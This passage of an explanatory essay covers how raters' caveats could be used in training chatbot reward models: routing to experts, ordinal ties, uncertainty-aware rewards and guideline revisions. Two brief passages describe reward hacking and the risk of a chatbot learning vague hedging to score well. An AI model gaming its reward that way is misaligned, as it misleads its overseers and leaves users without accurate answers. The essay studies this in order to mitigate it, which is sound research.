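### Sending the question to someone else

When a rater writes that they lack the relevant knowledge, the obvious response is to ask someone who has it. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) reviews methods for doing this with medical images. In one method, approved and unknown experts label an image until the system reaches a set level of confidence or cost. The system then approves some of the unknown experts based on the estimated quality of their labels.

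Suppose an ordinary rater earns $0.60 per comparison, while a pharmacist earns $60 an hour and takes four minutes, or $4 worth of time, for each one. The original 1,000 ratings would cost $600, and having a pharmacist redo the 700 doubtful ones would cost $2,800. But if ten people had rated each pair, those 700 ratings might cover as few as 70 pairs, and one pharmacist's opinion on each pair would cost $280 in total.

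The type of caveat matters most when caveats are used to decide who should handle a comparison next. The pharmacist has little to settle when a competent rater writes "They are almost the same," and an unclear prompt should go back to whoever wrote it.

Routing misses raters who don't realize they lack the expertise to judge a comparison, because they write no caveat. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of comparisons without caveats, which would show how many errors routing misses. One of the reviewed methods picks experts by how often they agree with the majority, but that would be a mistake here because it would rule out the pharmacist whom the novices outvoted.

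### Training only what the rater judged

The treatment of uncertainty in CheXpert's "ignore" models was narrower than dropping an X-ray. If a report was unsure about edema but clear about a fracture, training skipped edema and still used the fracture. A developer can do the same with a preference by giving the reward model separate scores for correctness and style:

$$\Delta_{\text{informed}} = \Delta_{\text{correct}} + \Delta_{\text{style}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{uninformed}} = \Delta_{\text{style}}$$

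In the medical example, the 700 caveated ratings train only the style score and the other 300 train the sum, so all 1,000 labels remain in use.

The 700 labels add nothing to the overall verdict on these pairs. The total gap of +1 still depends on the 300 informed ratings, and its standard error is still about 0.13. The labels help with other answers, because a reward model that has learned style from non-expert ratings needs fewer expert ratings to learn the rest.

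Some reward models already separate qualities in this way. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) predicts a distribution for each of several attributes instead of a single overall score. Assigning an uninformed rater's choice to the right attribute is difficult, however. In the ibuprofen example, Answer B is longer partly because it includes the kidney warning. The extra length looks like poor style to a novice, so training a style score on novices' choices would lower the score of answers that include the warning. The method works best when raters can judge an aspect without understanding the rest, as with spelling or whether a table displays properly.

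### Ties and grades

Training can use a caveat about a near tie without any special method if the form lets raters record one. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the loss above with $w = 1$ and set $z$ from the rater's answer: 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same", and a value between them for "slightly better". They suggest telling raters what "slightly better" means, for example that 75% of people would prefer this answer. Otherwise the developer has to guess which value to give it.

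They trained two small models on labels of increasing detail and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties produced most of the gain. On held-out data from the training source, the differences were under one percentage point.

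In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and varied the share of ties. Even when three-quarters of the labels were ties, accuracy on RewardBench stayed within about a point of its level with no ties. When every label was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a reward model can fit such data by giving every answer the same score.

These labels came from a strong reward model rather than people. The model scored the answers, and the researchers drew each label so that the average matched the model's probability. Their theory assumes that people's labels are also right on average. They compare this to a contest, described in a 1907 article, in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198. The assumption fails for uninformed medical raters, because their errors all lean towards style and so don't average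 out.

The most common mistake would be to record "I can't judge this" as a tie. In the medical example, that gives the correct answer 57% of the vote and shrinks the reward gap between the two answers from 1 to 0.28. The reward model would learn to score a correct answer and a wrong one nearly the same because of 700 people who had said only that they couldn't tell which was better.

A slider has the same ambiguity. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) let people compare two robot movements with a slider. Two user studies suggested that the robot learned more effectively from the slider than from plain choices. The model allows for people who push the slider to the end more readily than others. But a slider left in the middle means "no preference", and a person who didn't understand the movements might leave it there too.

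If a dataset has only one choice per pair, a developer could try to estimate how contested each pair is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model vote ten times on each pair, then trained a reward model with a larger margin in the loss when the votes agreed. On 106 test pairs with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of popular opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The test is small, and the method uses the language model's votes in place of measured disagreement among raters.

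### Reward models that know less than they seem to

Doubt can also enter at the last phase, when the chatbot learns from the scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that output both a score $r$ and an estimate of its uncertainty $u$. One common design trains several small scoring layers on the same language model, then uses their average as $r$ and their standard deviation as $u$. The range for an answer is

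$$r \pm \beta u$$

where $\beta$ sets its width. A cautious developer can train the chatbot on the bottom of the range. If answer A scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and answer B scores 0.7 with 0.1, then with $\beta = 1$ their lower ends are 0.4 and 0.6, and B wins. In the experiments, the size of the reward model and the model it started from mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty.

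*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward when several value estimates disagree or when raters gave an action very different scores. The method cut reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, by up to 93.6%. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with three synthetic annotators, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

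Both approaches would miss the ibuprofen problem. If 700 novices consistently prefer the tidy answer, they disagree little, and several scoring layers trained on their choices will agree too. Singha assumes that these two kinds of uncertainty limit the error in a reward, but here both are small and the error is large.

A developer could use caveats to train a second model that predicts how often raters of a given answer would say they couldn't judge it, and lower the reward where that rate is high. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does something related by fitting a mean and a spread to the disagreement among several raters, but disagreement is different from raters saying they can't judge. The developer would also need to check the predicted caveat rate while using it, because training would push the chatbot toward answers that lower it.

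### Changing the instructions

Some caveats are more useful to the people who write the rating guidelines than as training data. If 40 raters ask whether friendliness counts for more than accuracy, the guideline writers could add a rule that would settle the matter for all later ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend correcting the task and reserving personalised models for people whose values really differ.

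*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offers some evidence that better instructions help. With improved instructions for judging answers about images, all three annotators agreed on correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better judgements, since a rule such as "prefer the shorter answer" would also produce it.

OpenAI has tried turning people's comments into written criteria. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 sensitive prompts. Participants then scored six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

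The researchers score an answer with the full version by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 has a weight of 12, while one that a single participant writes and rates at 10 has a weight of 10. This protects the score from eccentric suggestions, but it would also let a popular request for brevity outweigh a single pharmacist's request to mention the kidneys.

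The criteria predicted new rankings moderately well. For 140 prompts, 982 people ranked three answers each. When two answers were compared, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about three-quarters of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the short version of the criteria did as well as the full one. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare finished models, not to train one.

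To clean the data, language models removed entries that didn't follow the instructions, such as "+1" and "I like this", along with unclear or irrelevant ones. They would probably have removed caveats too, since "I don't know enough about this" isn't a criterion for an answer. A developer who wants both criteria and caveats should collect them in separate boxes.

Someone also has to decide which comments should lead to a rule change. When OpenAI used public feedback to revise its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Raters' questions would need similar sorting. After adding a rule, the developer may also need to relabel older examples, because they were rated under a different understanding of the task.

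### Side effects

Discounting doubtful labels reduces learning on hard subjects. Suppose 70% of medical ratings and 10% of cookery ratings have caveats, and the developer gives caveated labels a weight of 0.2. A thousand medical ratings then count as 440 and a thousand cookery ratings as 920, so cookery has about twice as much weight in training the reward model. Scaling the medical labels back up would also restore the influence of the uninformed ones, so the developer needs to collect more medical ratings from informed raters instead.

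Another risk is that the chatbot learns to be vague. If the developer lowers the reward for answers that raters can't check, the chatbot could raise its score by making fewer claims. It might say "It depends on your situation, so ask a professional" instead of giving an exact dose and the reason for it.

Some more hedging might be welcome, because ordinary training has discouraged it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Raters showed a similar dislike of doubt. Those models are old, so a developer today would have to measure how much a model already hedges before deciding whether more hedging was an improvement. Tests should include questions with known answers, so that a chatbot loses marks for hedging on questions it could have answered correctly.

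Caveats also cost money. If each one takes 30 seconds to write and raters earn $9 an hour, 1,000 comparisons cost an extra $75. That would pay for 125 more ordinary comparisons or about 19 from the pharmacist. Extraction by a language model is cheap by comparison, but paying people to check the output is not.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on the same human ratings with and without the raters' caveats. CheXpert tested the use of experts' doubts about images, and the weighting methods mostly infer reliability from votes. We therefore don't know whether using caveats would improve chatbots, or by how much.

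A fair test of using caveats in training would be relatively simple. Raters would write down any caveats they had about each comparison, and researchers would train several reward models that differed only in how they used those caveats. One would ignore them, one would drop the labels that had them, and others would weight the labels or restrict them to the aspect judged. Another model should use the same caveats shuffled among comparisons within each subject. If it did as well as the model with the real caveats, the benefit would come from information about the subject rather than from what raters wrote about particular comparisons.

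The researchers would have to test the models against experts' judgements. If they used held-out choices by the same raters, a model would gain accuracy by predicting the raters' uninformed preference for tidy answers, so the model that ignored the caveats might score higher. With 2,000 expert-checked pairs, and the two models disagreeing on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gain of two points, but the researchers would need several times as many pairs to report results for each kind of caveat.
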